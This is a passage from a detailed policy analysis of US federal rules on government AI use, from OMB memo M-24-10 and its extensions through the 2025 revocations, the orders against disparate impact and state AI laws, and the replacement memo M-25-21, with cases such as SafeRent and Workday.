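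VA acknowledged in the entry that monitoring had found the model's performance "degrading over time" and said it was preparing an update. It added that every patient the model identified was clinically complex and deserved attention anyway. That is a fair answer about false alarms, but it does not help patients whom a deteriorating model fails to flag.

VA relies on its clinicians for human oversight. The program gives them only general guidelines, so they must judge for themselves what each patient needs. Government Executive's *AI-based suicide prevention efforts at VA always have human involvement, official says* (2025) quotes a VA official telling lawmakers that the official knew of no plans to replace providers with AI for treatment.

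The individual protections fit this model poorly. A veteran it flags receives an offer of help, which is hardly an adverse decision. A veteran it misses may suffer much more, but gets no notice and has nothing to appeal, because nobody made a decision about them. For a system like this, the public has to depend on the tests and the comparisons between groups.

Friedler and Selbst cite VA's assessment of REACH VET, a suicide prevention tool, as an example of the careful assessments VA completed for systems operating without an extension. If VA had been unable to comply, switching off the tool might have led to deaths. For such cases, OMB let a chief AI officer waive a practice that would increase overall risks to safety or rights.

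### Extensions, waivers and a bias test at Homeland Security

An agency had to request an extension by October 15, 2024, and explain why a particular use could not comply in time, how it was limiting the risks in the meantime, and how it would eventually meet every requirement. OMB would not renew an extension after the first year. Waivers had no fixed end, but they excused a system only from specified practices.

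The Department of Homeland Security identified 39 covered uses, 29 of them in operation. Hysen reported that 24 of those complied by the deadline and that OMB had granted extensions for the other five. The five were a translation app, two tools for searching social media and other public sources, a body scanner, and a program that picks out faces in video evidence. The department needed more information from suppliers about training data, accuracy and monitoring. Hysen granted no waivers.

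One of the 24 was the Hurricane Score, ICE's prediction of whether a noncitizen released from detention will stop complying with a monitoring program. It is based on factors such as earlier violations, time in the program and whether the person has a travel document. Hysen classed the score as rights-impacting because officers used it as one of many factors in their decisions. ICE therefore had to meet the minimum practices or stop using it.

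The department's review found that ICE had not tested the score enough for bias. Hysen's team and ICE then compared the score's predictions with records of who had absconded. Hysen said its accuracy did not vary meaningfully by age, gender or nation of origin, and that ICE would keep running the test.

This is good evidence that the memo made an agency do something useful, but weaker evidence that the score is fair, because Hysen gave no figures and did not mention race. A score can also be equally accurate for two groups but make different kinds of mistakes, as ProPublica's 2016 investigation of pretrial scores suggested. For example, the errors may be mostly false alarms for one group and mostly missed cases for the other.

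### The 2024 inventory

OMB's *2024 Federal Agency AI Use Case Inventory* (December 2024) was the first to show which government AI the memo covered. It lists 1,757 uses from 37 agencies, of which 227, or 13 percent, affected rights or safety. The previous consolidated list had 710 uses in total, according to FedScoop (2024). Some of the increase reflected better reporting. Homeland Security, for example, decided to disclose at least some information about sensitive uses it had kept off its list.

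As more agencies reported, OMB's *2024 Federal AI Use Case Inventory* (2025) grew to 2,133 uses from 41 agencies by January 23, 2025. Of these, 351, or about 16 percent, affected rights or safety. Much of the increase probably came from the Justice Department, which reported 140 covered uses, according to Friedler and Selbst. VA and Homeland Security accounted for 184 of the 227 covered uses in the December count, so most of the Justice Department's uses must have been added later.

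The CIO Council's *Executive Order 13960 AI Use Case Inventories Reference* (2024) reports that 206 of the 227 covered uses in December, or 91 percent, had received extensions. Those 206 would still be 59 percent of the larger January total. Federal chief information officer Clare Martorana therefore greatly understated how common extensions were when she wrote that OMB had granted them "in select cases" (Martorana, 2025, *AI in Action*).

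An agency could need an extension for a system that lacked only one required practice. Martorana reported that agencies had completed impact assessments for more than 80 percent of covered uses and independent evaluations for more than 70 percent. They had made less progress on protections for individuals. Nearly half of the rights-impacting uses had a way to appeal, to opt out, or both.

Neither Martorana nor the CIO Council said how many systems, if any, agencies had switched off for failing to comply. OMB also considered whether denying an extension would interrupt critical government services. The threat of a shutdown may have encouraged agencies to comply, but in the first year OMB mostly gave them more time. OMB replaced the memo in April 2025, before a one-year extension could run out.

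Agencies also differed widely in which uses they counted as covered. VA had 145 of the 227 covered uses in December. Nextgov/FCW's *VA accounts for majority of all agencies’ safety- and rights-impacting AI* (2025) contrasts this with the Department of Health and Human Services, which reported 271 uses but marked only four as affecting rights or safety. Some difference was likely because VA treats patients directly and many of its uses are medical devices, but a gap this large suggests that the counts also depended partly on how strictly each agency read the definitions.

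The number of extensions is a poor guide to the quality of an agency's work, because an agency that admitted it needed more time could look worse than one that filled in the form carelessly. Friedler and Selbst found that almost all of VA's covered uses had extensions, while the Justice Department took none. Yet the Justice Department answered "None" when asked for the key risks of every system in operation that it had to assess. It gave this answer even for ShotSpotter, which listens for gunshots, although research funded by the department had raised concerns about it.

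### Where the memo did not reach

The intelligence agencies did not have to follow the minimum practices, and the memo did not apply to AI used as part of a national security system. The Defense Department had to apply the practices to its other covered AI, but could publish totals instead of listing each use. Some commenters feared that agencies would label policing or immigration tools as national security systems to avoid the rules. OMB replied that federal law limits what can receive that label, and that Executive Order 14110 had reserved such systems for a separate memorandum, which Biden issued in October 2024.

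The memo affected private companies only as suppliers. An agency buying a risk-scoring tool had to obtain enough information to assess it, or test it by feeding it cases and observing the results. In September 2024, a second OMB memo, M-24-18, applied the safeguards to purchasing.

The memo also did not cover state governments, even when they spent federal money. Commenters asked OMB to make the practices a condition of federal funding, but OMB answered that such funding was beyond the memo's scope. It only encouraged agencies to consider the practices when setting grant conditions. The binding rules therefore did not cover the state-run Medicaid systems that had wrongly cut people's home care, though those cuts were among the best-documented harms behind the rights-based framing.

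Even within the federal government, the memo's "principal basis" test was narrower than the Blueprint's, which covered any system with the potential to "meaningfully impact" someone's rights, opportunities or access. If a federal agency used AI to score job applicants but its recruiters also read every application, the score could easily affect who got an interview, so the Blueprint would cover the system. Under the memo, the agency's chief AI officer could argue that the recruiters' reading was the principal basis for the decision and remove the system from the rules. Hysen did not do this with the Hurricane Score, but another officer might have.

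People harmed by an agency's AI could not rely on the memo in court, because OMB stated that the memo created no rights for the public. They could still sue under other laws, such as the constitutional guarantee of due process. OMB and the agencies were responsible for enforcing the memo.

### The memo and the model-reporting duty compared

M-24-10 and the Commerce Department's reporting requirement both carried out parts of Executive Order 14110 but had little else in common. An agency could violate M-24-10 with a small regression model, while the Commerce requirement could oblige a company to report on a model that no one had yet used.

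| | M-24-10 | Reporting duty in section 4.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | AI output is a principal basis for a decision that significantly affects rights or safety, or directly produces an action that could affect safety | A company develops or plans a potential dual-use foundation model, with an interim threshold of 10^26 training operations for most models, or someone acquires, develops or possesses a very large computing cluster |
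| Duty-holder | Federal agencies, except the intelligence agencies | AI developers and those who hold large clusters |
| Legal source | AI in Government Act, Advancing American AI Act, OMB's older authority over federal information technology, and section 10 of Executive Order 14110 | Defense Production Act, through section 4.2 of Executive Order 14110 |
| Sanction | The agency must stop using the AI, unless it has an extension or waiver | The Defense Production Act allows a fine of up to $10,000 or a year in prison for willfully withholding required information, but the government cannot use the duty to stop a model's training or release |

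## What was revoked in 2025 and what each revocation ended

Biden's reporting duty for AI developers and the OMB memos on federal agencies' use of AI both depended on Executive Order 14110. Donald Trump revoked that order on January 20, 2025, the day he returned to office. The instruction to collect reports from developers ended immediately, but the memos stayed in force for more than ten weeks because they also rested on statutes. Trump signed three more orders that year that affected Biden's AI policy or the civil rights law behind it.

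| Order | Ended at once | Placed under review or marked for change | Left in force |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14148, January 20, 2025 | Executive Order 14110 and two orders on racial equity | Everything agencies had done under the revoked orders | The OMB memos, the AI statutes and the Defense Production Act |
| 14179, January 23, 2025 | Nothing further | Actions taken under Executive Order 14110, and both OMB memos | The memos, until OMB replaced them on April 3 |
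| 14281, April 23, 2025 | Presidential approval of parts of the Justice Department's civil rights regulations | Regulations, pending cases and court settlements based on disparate impact | Civil rights statutes and private lawsuits |
| 14365, December 11, 2025 | Nothing | State AI laws, and federal grants to states that have them | The state laws themselves |

### The first week

The White House's *Executive Order 14148* (2025) is mostly a list of revoked orders and memoranda. Trump put the total at 78 in a follow-up that March, *Executive Order 14236* (2025). Executive Order 14110 appears on the list between an order on COVID-19 vaccination and one on sanctions in the West Bank. In the opening section of Executive Order 14148, Trump attacked Biden's policies on borders, climate, and diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI), but he gave no reason specific to AI.

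The revoked orders also included Biden's equity orders of January 2021 and February 2023. Their revocation ended the presidential instruction for agencies to use AI "in a manner that advances equity", and the Blueprint's definition of algorithmic discrimination was no longer part of a binding order.

The revocations stopped continuing duties more than they undid finished work. Nearly all the fixed deadlines in Executive Order 14110 had already passed, and revoking the order did not withdraw documents it had requested, such as the Treasury's advice to banks. Trump told the directors of the White House councils on domestic and economic policy to review what agencies had done under the revoked orders and to rescind, replace or amend it as appropriate. The national security adviser had 45 days to recommend which of Biden's national security memoranda to rescind, so the October 2024 memorandum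 on AI was not rescinded on the first day either.

Trump left his own 2020 order on government AI in place. The companies' voluntary commitments of 2023 were also not on the list of revocations, since they were promises rather than presidential orders.

Three days later came the White House's *Executive Order 14179* (2025). Trump wrote in it that "this order revokes certain existing AI policies", but it revoked none by name, and Executive Order 14110 was already gone. It set up a more specific review:

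1. The president's science adviser, his adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, and the national security adviser would examine every action taken under Executive Order 14110.
2. They would identify any that conflicted with a new policy, which was to "sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance".
3. Agency heads would suspend, revise or rescind those actions, or propose to do so, where the law allowed.
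4. If that took time, agencies would grant every available exemption in the meantime.

An agency could withdraw a guidance document quickly under these terms, but it still had to follow the usual procedure to repeal a regulation.

Trump dealt with the two OMB memos separately, telling OMB to revise them "as necessary" within 60 days, by March 24. OMB issued replacements ten days late and kept a version of the minimum practices.

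On March 17, Trump notified the Speaker of the House that he had revoked Executive Order 14110, in a letter printed as *House Document 119-28* (White House, 2025). The letter cited two laws on emergency powers, one of which Biden had relied on for the part of his order about foreign customers of American cloud companies.

### The reporting duty and the unfinished rule

Trump revoked the instruction in section 4.2 of Biden's order but left in place the Defense Production Act, which gave the Commerce Department the power to question developers. The department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) had relied on that power for its January 2024 survey and its proposed rule on quarterly reports.

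The survey was a one-time demand for information, so once companies had answered it, the revocation had nothing left to cancel. Winston & Strawn's client alert *Commerce Prepares for an AI Warfare Future With Quarterly Reports* (2024) explains that under BIS's existing rules, nobody has to report until BIS issues a survey. So after the revocation, a company such as xAI would have had to describe its training only if BIS had asked.

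BIS could probably send AI developers another survey without a new order from the president. AGORA's *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024) reproduces the proposed rule, in which BIS cited the Defense Production Act, a 2012 executive order and Executive Order 14110 as its three sources of authority. Trump's list of revocations did not include the 2012 order. BIS would still face the same argument over whether the Defense Production Act authorizes such surveys.

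The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) never finalized its proposed AI reporting rule, and appears to have abandoned it without a formal withdrawal. AGORA still lists the rule as proposed, and BIS still had its 2024 announcement of it online in September 2026. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Exports, Trade Remedy Proceedings Among Rules on DOC Docket*, a summary of Commerce's regulatory plans from 2025, lists 19 planned rules and two withdrawn proposals, none of which is the AI reporting rule. That absence is weak evidence by itself, because the summary covers only rules that affect international trade.

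BIS also dropped a more important AI rule without formally withdrawing it. In January 2025, just before Biden left office, it had issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which set worldwide licensing terms for advanced chips and some model weights. Miller & Chevalier's *BIS Export Controls 2025 Year-in-Review and 2026 Mid-Year Update* (2026) reports that BIS announced on May 13, 2025, two days before companies had to comply in full, that it was rescinding the rule. More than a year later, the rule was still in the Code of Federal Regulations, but BIS was not enforcing it. BIS had even less reason to withdraw the reporting rule formally, because it was only a proposal and not legally binding.

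A later administration could not easily resume the work BIS stopped. It would have to replace the reference to a revoked order, and it would be relying on public comments from October 2024 about an industry that has changed a great deal since.

Without a standing requirement that developers report what they were about to train, the government lost its planned source of early warning. It could still test models through the renamed AI Safety Institute if developers agreed.

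### Burden and ideology

In Executive Order 14179, Trump justified discarding Biden's AI policies by calling them "barriers to American AI innovation" and saying AI systems had to be "free from ideological bias or engineered social agendas". By December 2025 he was describing Biden's Executive Order 14110 as an attempt to "paralyze this industry".

The word "paralyze" is hard to reconcile with what Biden's order required of companies. BIS expected few companies to report, and those could still train and release whatever they liked. The argument about burden is stronger as a prediction about later rules. Developers could reasonably expect more of them, because BIS wanted to ask open-ended questions and the White House had presented the companies' voluntary commitments as a first step toward binding obligations. Trump revoked the order before BIS had finished the first rule, so nobody can say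 how much such rules would have slowed the industry.

Trump's charge of ideology fits some parts of Biden's policy much better than others. The equity orders and section 7 of Executive Order 14110 committed the government to the contested view that unequal effects on protected groups can amount to discrimination even if nobody intended them. The reporting duty involved equity only through Biden's definition of red-teaming, which BIS copied into the proposed rule. Trump revoked section 7 and the reporting duty together because they were in the same order, though his charge gave him little reason to end the reporting duty.

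In July 2025 Trump issued an order, Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government, that turned the argument about ideology into a purchasing rule. According to Morrison Foerster's *A Call to Action*, developers of large language models who wanted federal contracts were told not to manipulate answers "in favor of ideological dogmas such as DEI." The law firm noted that developers already work hard to manage bias in their data because doing so makes models more accurate. Civil rights groups argued that the order could discourage developers from correcting known biases. That worry is reasonable for chatbots, but the order has little bearing on the risk scores and eligibility tools at the center of the rights-based framing, because those tools are usually not language models.

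### The Blueprint and the agencies' guidance

The Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights was not on Trump's list of revocations because it had no legal force to revoke. It left the White House website on January 20, when the new administration replaced Biden's site, as incoming administrations routinely do. The National Archives keeps a copy. The removal took away no legal rights, but an agency looking for current advice on automated decisions would no longer find the Blueprint on the White House site.

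The agencies' guidance mattered more in practice, because it explained how existing law applied to software. The Leadership Conference's *Trump’s Executive Order*, a chapter of its January 2026 report on AI and civil rights, records two documents that agencies removed from their websites in the early days of the administration:

- **Hiring.** In May 2023, the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC) had published advice on checking whether selection software has an adverse impact on protected groups under Title VII, the main federal law on employment discrimination.
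- **Housing.** In April 2024, the Department of Housing and Urban Development had explained how the Fair Housing Act applies to tenant screening. Biden had asked for this guidance in section 7 of Executive Order 14110.

The EEOC published its advice five months before Executive Order 14110, so the order's revocation does not explain why the advice was removed. The administration was already turning against the legal theory behind both documents. The removals did not change the legal duties of employers and landlords, and civil rights groups keep copies online. But a small landlord who buys a screening program is now less likely to come across a plain explanation of what the law requires.

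For credit, disparate impact was written into the regulations under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, so the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau had to propose a new rule to remove it. In November 2025, it proposed a rule that would do so.

### Why intent is hard to find in a model

American law distinguishes disparate impact from disparate treatment, which usually means deliberately treating someone worse because of race, sex or another protected trait.

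*Antidiscrimination Law in an AI-Pervaded World* (Banks, Charles and colleagues, 2026) explains why disparate treatment is a poor fit for AI, using the example of a lender that trains a model to predict who will default. The data does not include race, but the model learns that people who shop at certain stores, bank at certain banks or live in certain neighborhoods default more often. Those facts are associated with race because of segregation and unequal wealth, so the model partly reconstructs race while predicting defaults. No person wanted to exclude Black applicants and the model has no intentions, so a court looking for intent would find none. It would probably find no racial classification either, because the Supreme Court defines that term narrowly and does not count factors that are merely correlated with race.

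The Leadership Conference's *Disparate Impact as Uniquely Relevant in the Age of AI* describes several cases in which the difference between disparate impact and intentional discrimination decided the outcome. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with anxiety and depression, applied for more than 100 jobs through software made by Workday and got none of them. One rejection arrived within an hour. In July 2024 a federal judge dismissed his claim of intentional discrimination because he had too little evidence of intent, but let his disparate impact claims continue. Mobley has not proved that the software was biased, but without disparate impact he would have lost his discrimination case before anyone examined how the software worked.

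Mary Louis had paid her rent on time for 16 years, but a score from SafeRent Solutions led to the rejection of her rental application. The score did not properly count housing vouchers, through which a public authority pays about 73 percent of the rent. For an apartment costing $1,500 a month, the authority would pay $1,095 and the tenant $405, but SafeRent would score the applicant almost as if she had to pay the full $1,500. Black and Hispanic people make up a disproportionate share of voucher holders, so this error about income produced a racial disparity. SafeRent settled for almost $2.3 million and agreed to let outside experts validate its future scoring systems.

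A test of intent can miss even deliberate exclusion. In 2023 a renter and a housing nonprofit sued over a leasing chatbot configured to reject voucher holders. The Fair Housing Act does not prohibit discrimination by source of income, so the plaintiffs had to argue that the policy had a disparate impact by race.

Removing every proxy for race would not necessarily solve the problem. Upstart, a company that uses AI to make lending decisions, accepted an independent monitor after critics accused it of discrimination. The monitor found that the model did not use proxies for race but still approved Black applicants at lower rates. It also found alternative versions that would narrow the gap. Several models can often predict about equally well but treat groups differently. A company has little reason to look for the fairer one if the law prohibits only intentional discrimination.

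Disparate impact claims can also expose intentional discrimination. Outsiders rarely know what data a model uses, but if a lawsuit over the model's effects survives the first stage, the plaintiff can demand internal records. Those records might show that the company used race or sex.

### The order against disparate impact

Trump's third order, Executive Order 14281, *Restoring Equality of Opportunity and Meritocracy* (2025), does not mention AI. It set a federal policy of eliminating disparate impact liability "to the maximum degree possible". The order may have done more damage to the rights-based framing than the revocation of Executive Order 14110, because it weakened federal enforcement against private companies and states as well as the government's own rules. A Justice Department memo had already narrowed enforcement in February, according to Harvard's Environmental and Energy Law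 Program.

The order had its most complete effect on Title VI, the part of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 that bars racial discrimination by recipients of federal money. Title VI prohibits only intentional discrimination, but agencies had added disparate impact through regulations, which need the president's approval. Trump revoked the approvals given in 1966 and 1973 to the relevant parts of the Justice Department's regulations. On December 10, 2025, the department issued a rule removing those parts, effective immediately, without proposing it or seeking public comment first. Trump also told the attorney general to start repealing or amending similar regulations at every other agency.

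Private citizens have not been able to sue under these regulations since a Supreme Court decision in 2001, so when the government stops enforcing them, nobody else can. For example, a police department might use Justice Department money to buy a crime forecasting program that sends officers disproportionately to Black neighborhoods without good reason. Residents can no longer ask the Justice Department to act on that effect alone under its Title VI rules.

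Trump could not repeal the statutes on employment and housing, so he told agencies to make enforcing disparate impact liability a low priority. They had 45 days to reassess pending investigations and lawsuits based on it, and 90 days to reassess existing court settlements and injunctions. The EEOC moved to close most of its disparate impact cases by September 30, according to The Daily Signal's *SHOT TO THE HEART OF DEI*, which supports the policy.

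The order had less immediate effect on AI cases than this suggests. Bloomberg Law's *Trump’s Disparate Impact Blow Makes AI Bias Claims Even Tougher* (2025) described enforcement against AI bias at work as "already scarce" before Trump signed it. Private suits also continued. In May 2025 the judge in the Workday case let other older applicants join Mobley's age claim, and in July the judge ordered the company to identify employers that had used its AI features. Massachusetts also reached a $2.5 million settlement that month with the student lender Earnest, after the state alleged that the company's model disadvantaged Black and Hispanic borrowers. But the Justice Department had supported Louis against SafeRent, and a tenant bringing the same case now is unlikely to get that help.

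The administration defended the order on grounds of fairness and merit. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2025) argued that disparate-impact theory discriminates by pressing companies to "rebalance outcomes along racial lines". Trump wrote in the order that any difference in outcomes can create a "near insurmountable presumption" of discrimination, and that employers therefore avoid useful tests for fear of lawsuits. The Center for Equal Opportunity's *A Seismic Shift for Equal Opportunity*, which welcomed a later step in the same campaign, called disparate impact the main legal weapon for enforcing diversity quotas.

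The Leadership Conference replied that this misstates the law. The critics are clearly right about the legal standard, and "near insurmountable" is wrong. A plaintiff first has to show that a particular practice causes a significant disparity. The company can then show that the practice serves a business necessity. If the company succeeds, the plaintiff must identify a less discriminatory alternative. Title VII also expressly bans quotas.

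They are less convincing about how employers behave. In *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009), the city of New Haven had thrown out the results of a firefighters' promotion exam because almost everyone who scored high enough was white and none were Black, and it feared a disparate impact suit. The Supreme Court held that the city had acted without good evidence that the exam was unlawful, and had thereby discriminated against the firefighters who passed. An employer might abandon a useful hiring program out of the same fear. Still, the Court dealt with the problem by demanding better evidence from employers, without abolishing disparate impact.

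The constitutionality of disparate-impact liability is a more open question than either side admits. Trump called it "wholly inconsistent with the Constitution", although the Supreme Court had upheld it under the Fair Housing Act in 2015. The Leadership Conference relies on that decision and considers the constitutional objection wrong. Banks and colleagues also support disparate impact, but they call its statutory foundations "rickety" and see the Court's growing insistence on colorblindness as a threat that will outlast Trump. If a lender compares two equally accurate AI models and chooses the one with the smaller racial gap, a court might one day treat that choice as an unlawful use of race, even though no applicant's race affects their own score.

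In June 2026 the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel went further, in two opinions cited by Banks and colleagues. The first found the EEOC's guidance on disparate impact under Title VII unconstitutional, and the second found that the Equal Credit Opportunity Act does not create disparate-impact liability. The opinions guide the executive branch but do not bind courts. Congress wrote disparate impact into Title VII in 1991, and workers can still sue under it, so the Daily Signal was wrong to conclude that rejected applicants can no longer sue over aptitude tests. The credit opinion could matter more if judges adopt it, because Massachusetts had relied partly on the Equal Credit Opportunity Act against Earnest.

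### The order against state AI laws

State law became more important as federal enforcement shrank. In April 2025, Trump told the attorney general to look for ways to challenge state rules on disparate impact, and on December 11 he signed an order aimed at state AI laws. The order (Federal Register, 2025) lists three objections to them: 50 different sets of rules are hard for companies to follow, especially start-ups; some states regulate beyond their borders; and some laws force companies to build "ideological bias" into models.

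Trump's example of ideological bias was a 2024 Colorado law that bans algorithmic discrimination. He put that term in quotation marks and wrote that the law "may even force AI models to produce false results" to avoid affecting protected groups differently. This reversed the White House's position in the Blueprint, which had treated algorithmic discrimination as a harm that developers should prevent.

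An executive order cannot cancel a state law, so Trump used indirect pressure:

- **Lawsuits.** The attorney general had 30 days to set up a task force whose only job is to challenge state AI laws in court.
- **A list of targets.** The Commerce Department had 90 days to identify "onerous" state laws, including any that require models to "alter their truthful outputs".
- **Money.** States with laws on that list would lose access to some federal broadband funds, as far as the law allows. Agencies would also consider attaching similar conditions to other grants.
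- **Federal rules.** The Federal Trade Commission would explain when its ban on deceptive business practices overrides state laws that require changes to truthful outputs. The Federal Communications Commission would consider a national disclosure standard.
- **Legislation.** White House advisers would draft a bill to override conflicting state laws.

The new argument about deception is that when a state makes a developer adjust a model to reduce bias, the adjusted output misleads consumers, which federal law forbids. JD Supra's *March 2026* notes that commentators called this theory untested. The Leadership Conference thought the administration's whole case for overriding state law was weak.

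The theory also assumes that a model's original output is the true one, which was not so in the SafeRent case, where counting the vouchers would have made the score both more accurate and less discriminatory. Upstart is a better example for the administration. It refused to adopt the monitor's fairer models because they predicted defaults and early repayments slightly less well, a difference the monitor thought too small to matter. A law requiring Upstart to switch would have made it give up some accuracy, which is a real loss. But a credit score is a forecast, and using a slightly less accurate forecast is different from telling a borrower something false.

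Trump told his advisers not to propose overriding state laws on child safety, most aspects of data centers, or a state government's own purchase and use of AI. The last exception would let states keep their safeguards for Medicaid software, but that exception applies only to the proposed bill, not to the litigation task force.

Some states moved in the opposite direction after Trump's April order. Allen and Timko report in *More States Uphold Disparate Impact Theory Despite Federal Opposition* that California, New York, New Jersey and Illinois have since written disparate impact into state law. A New Jersey job applicant rejected by a biased filter may therefore still get help from state officials. In a state without such a law, the applicant would probably have to find a lawyer and sue under Title VII.

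## The safeguards for government AI that stayed after 2025

On April 3, 2025, OMB director Russell Vought replaced the 2024 memo on government AI with OMB's *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (2025), known as M-25-21. Trump had already revoked the order behind the old memo, but agencies still had to list their uses of AI, test the ones that could do serious harm, and stop using any that lacked the required safeguards. The new memo removed more of the protections for individuals. Agencies no longer had to tell people that AI had led to a decision against them, and they had to offer a human alternative only in pilot projects.

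The new memo is largely an edited version of the 2024 one. Friedler and Selbst count about 14,700 words in the 2024 memo and 9,700 in the new one. Some of the deleted sentences only repeated others, so it is sometimes hard to tell whether a cut changed the policy or just tidied the text.

### The two memos compared

| Subject | M-24-10 (March 2024) | M-25-21 (April 2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Definition of AI | From a 2018 defense statute; no system is too simple to count | The same |
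| Responsible official | A chief AI officer in each agency | The same |
| Public inventory | At least once a year | The same |
| Covered uses | Rights-impacting and safety-impacting AI | High-impact AI |
| Testing before use | In conditions close to real use | Must reflect expected real-world outcomes |
| Impact assessment | Purpose, benefits, risks and data, with a separate independent review | Similar, plus a cost analysis and a signature accepting the risk |
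| Monitoring | Continuing, with human review at least once a year | Continuing, with periodic human review where feasible |
| Human review and appeal | Rights-impacting AI, where practicable | All high-impact AI, when appropriate |
| Notice of an adverse decision | Yes | No |
| Opt-out | Rights-impacting AI, where practicable | Pilots only, when possible |
| Lawful but harmful bias | Agencies must reduce it | No specific duty |
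| Public consultation | Agencies must consult affected communities | Agencies must offer a way to send feedback, where appropriate |
| AI that does not comply | Stop, unless the agency has an extension or waiver | Stop, unless the agency has a waiver |

Vought did not change the definition of AI, so the requirements still apply to traditional statistical risk scores and still exempt software that only follows rules written by people. Intelligence agencies are still exempt from the minimum practices, and the memo still does not apply to AI in national security systems.

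The procedure became stricter in one respect, because a named official now has to sign the impact assessment and accept the risk after seeing any comments from an independent reviewer inside the agency. A signature makes it harder for an agency to claim later that nobody made the decision. But OMB wants officials to accept risk at "the lowest appropriate level" and encourages agencies to choose people who answer for the project's results, so the person signing may be the one who most wants the system to go ahead.

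Vought also cut Young's 2024 instruction not to use a covered system if its benefits did not meaningfully outweigh its risks. OMB had cited that rule when it refused to ban predictive policing and emotion recognition. Under M-25-21, an agency compares the expected benefits with its existing process, records the likely effects of using AI and of not using it, and stops using the AI if it cannot properly reduce the risks. The older test remains in Trump's 2020 order, which limits civilian agencies to AI whose benefits significantly outweigh its risks, but it is not in the new memo's checklist.

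A new exemption lets an agency run a pilot without the minimum practices if the pilot is limited in scale and duration and the chief AI officer certifies and tracks it. People must be able to opt in and out when possible, and the agency should still apply the practices where practicable. OMB did not specify a maximum number of people or months. The 2024 memo also encouraged pilots, but only as a final stage of testing with strong safeguards in place.

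OMB dropped extensions and gave every agency 365 days to comply, until April 3, 2026. Biden's one-year extensions would have run out by December 1, 2025, so systems behind schedule got four more months. OMB kept the waiver clause almost word for word.

### Which uses count as high-impact

AI is high-impact if its output is a principal basis for a decision or action with a "legal, material, binding, or significant effect" on any of the following:

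- civil rights, civil liberties or privacy;
- access to education, housing, insurance, credit, employment and other programs;
- access to critical government resources or services;
- human health and safety;
- critical infrastructure or public safety;
- strategic assets or resources.

This nearly merges the two old categories. It no longer lists harm to the climate or the environment as a separate ground, and it drops the word "equitable" before "access".

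The two lists of presumed uses had 28 entries in total, and the single new list has 15. Some of the difference is overlap, since most medical uses had been on both lists. But Vought also removed the entries on the integrity of elections and voting systems, measuring emotion or deception, copying a person's voice without consent, advising on child custody, and controlling industrial emissions. He removed all the entries on education too, such as detecting cheating, predicting students' progress and deciding who gets student aid.

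Removing a use from the list does not exempt it. The definition of high-impact AI still includes access to education, so a model that decided who received federal student aid would still qualify. The list matters in practice because an agency that decides a listed use is not high-impact must write down why and publish a summary. An agency that wrongly overlooks an unlisted use may leave no record.

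OMB also narrowed the presumption that listed uses are covered. The 2024 lists set a lower bar than the definition, so an agency had to treat an influential tool as covered until it justified removing it. The new list applies only to AI that is a principal basis for a decision, so an agency can argue that a tool that only influences decisions was never on the list.

Authority to take a listed use out of the rules has also passed to lower-ranking officials. In 2024, only the chief AI officer could do this, and had to report the decision to OMB. Now "an appropriate agency official" can decide and notify the chief AI officer in writing. The chief AI officer can overrule that official, and OMB sees the reasoning if it asks.

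### What a rejected applicant is told

Suppose a federal agency uses a model to decide who qualifies for a housing benefit, and the agency turns a woman down because a database has her income wrong. Under the 2024 memo, the agency had to tell her that AI had led to the refusal and how to contact someone about it. It also had to tell her about any right to appeal. Where practicable, she could have asked in advance for a person to handle her case.

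Under M-25-21, an applicant found ineligible with the help of an AI model should still get a timely human review and a chance to appeal, "when appropriate". But OMB does not require the agency to disclose that it used a model, so the applicant might spend the appeal disputing the eligibility rules when the real problem is a wrong number in a file they have never seen.

Other law gives a rejected applicant some protection. Due process can require a government to explain a refusal. She could also look for the model in the agency's public inventory, but few applicants would think to do so, and OMB dropped the requirement to describe each covered system there in plain language.

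Vought's appeal clause is broader than the 2024 memo's in one way. It applies to all high-impact AI, whereas the memo guaranteed an appeal process only for rights-impacting systems. Someone injured by a safety-impacting system could now also ask for a review, if they knew AI was involved.

Some opt-outs never depended on OMB. The Transportation Security Administration let travelers decline face scans before the 2024 memo, but Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026) describes airport opt-outs as still hard to find.

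Friedler and Selbst interpret the loss of notice and opt-out as a move toward risk regulation, in which an agency manages the dangers of a system as a whole and individuals have fewer ways to act on their own. They compare it with the European Union's AI Act, which also puts safety and fundamental rights into a single high-risk category. The comparison fits the structure of M-25-21 well but the appeal clause less well, since an appeal is the kind of individual remedy they describe as disappearing.

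### Bias and unlawful discrimination

The 2024 memo required agencies to reduce unlawful discrimination, "harmful bias", and disparities that made the government's treatment of people less equitable. A disparity could therefore require action even if it was legal.

M-25-21 still requires agencies to describe any information about protected groups in a system's data, document possible effects on civil rights, and plan how to reduce expected harms "such as unlawful discrimination". Agencies must also monitor their systems for effects that may violate civil rights law. OMB dropped the 2024 instructions to search for proxies for race or sex and to compare a system's performance across groups. The memo contains neither "equity" nor "bias". OMB even removed "automation bias", which means staff trusting a machine too much and has nothing to do with race or sex.

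Friedler and Selbst acknowledge that some of these changes could be editorial. After OMB merged the two categories, a second paragraph on monitoring for discrimination may have looked redundant. They still conclude that the weakening was probably deliberate, because the two words no longer appear at all and the remaining text mostly covers discrimination that is already illegal.

Another edit supports their conclusion. Both memos list ways AI can create risk. In 2024 the list included outputs that "are discriminatory or have a discriminatory effect". In 2025 the same item became outputs that "discriminate on the basis of a protected characteristic". The new version is one word longer, so OMB did not make this change to save space. It removed the reference to effects 20 days before Trump signed his order against disparate impact. That order narrowed what the administration would regard as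 unlawful.

Much now depends on the official in charge. Homeland Security tested Immigration and Customs Enforcement's Hurricane Score for bias because the 2024 memo required it. An official who wanted to repeat that test could rely on the monitoring clause in M-25-21, but one who did not could argue that the clause never mentions comparing groups. Friedler and Selbst similarly argue that the instruction to "implement appropriate mitigations" is vague enough for an agency to claim success after doing very little.

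### Why so much of the memo stayed

Friedler and Selbst find the continuity between the memos more striking than the differences. The definition of AI, the chief AI officers, the inventories, most of the minimum practices and the rule that agencies must comply or stop using the AI all remained under a president who opposed the policy behind them. Friedler worked on both the Blueprint and the 2024 memo, and so has an interest in showing that this work endured. But both memos are public, and comparing them largely supports the pair's conclusion. Friedler and Selbst are also open about what OMB removed.

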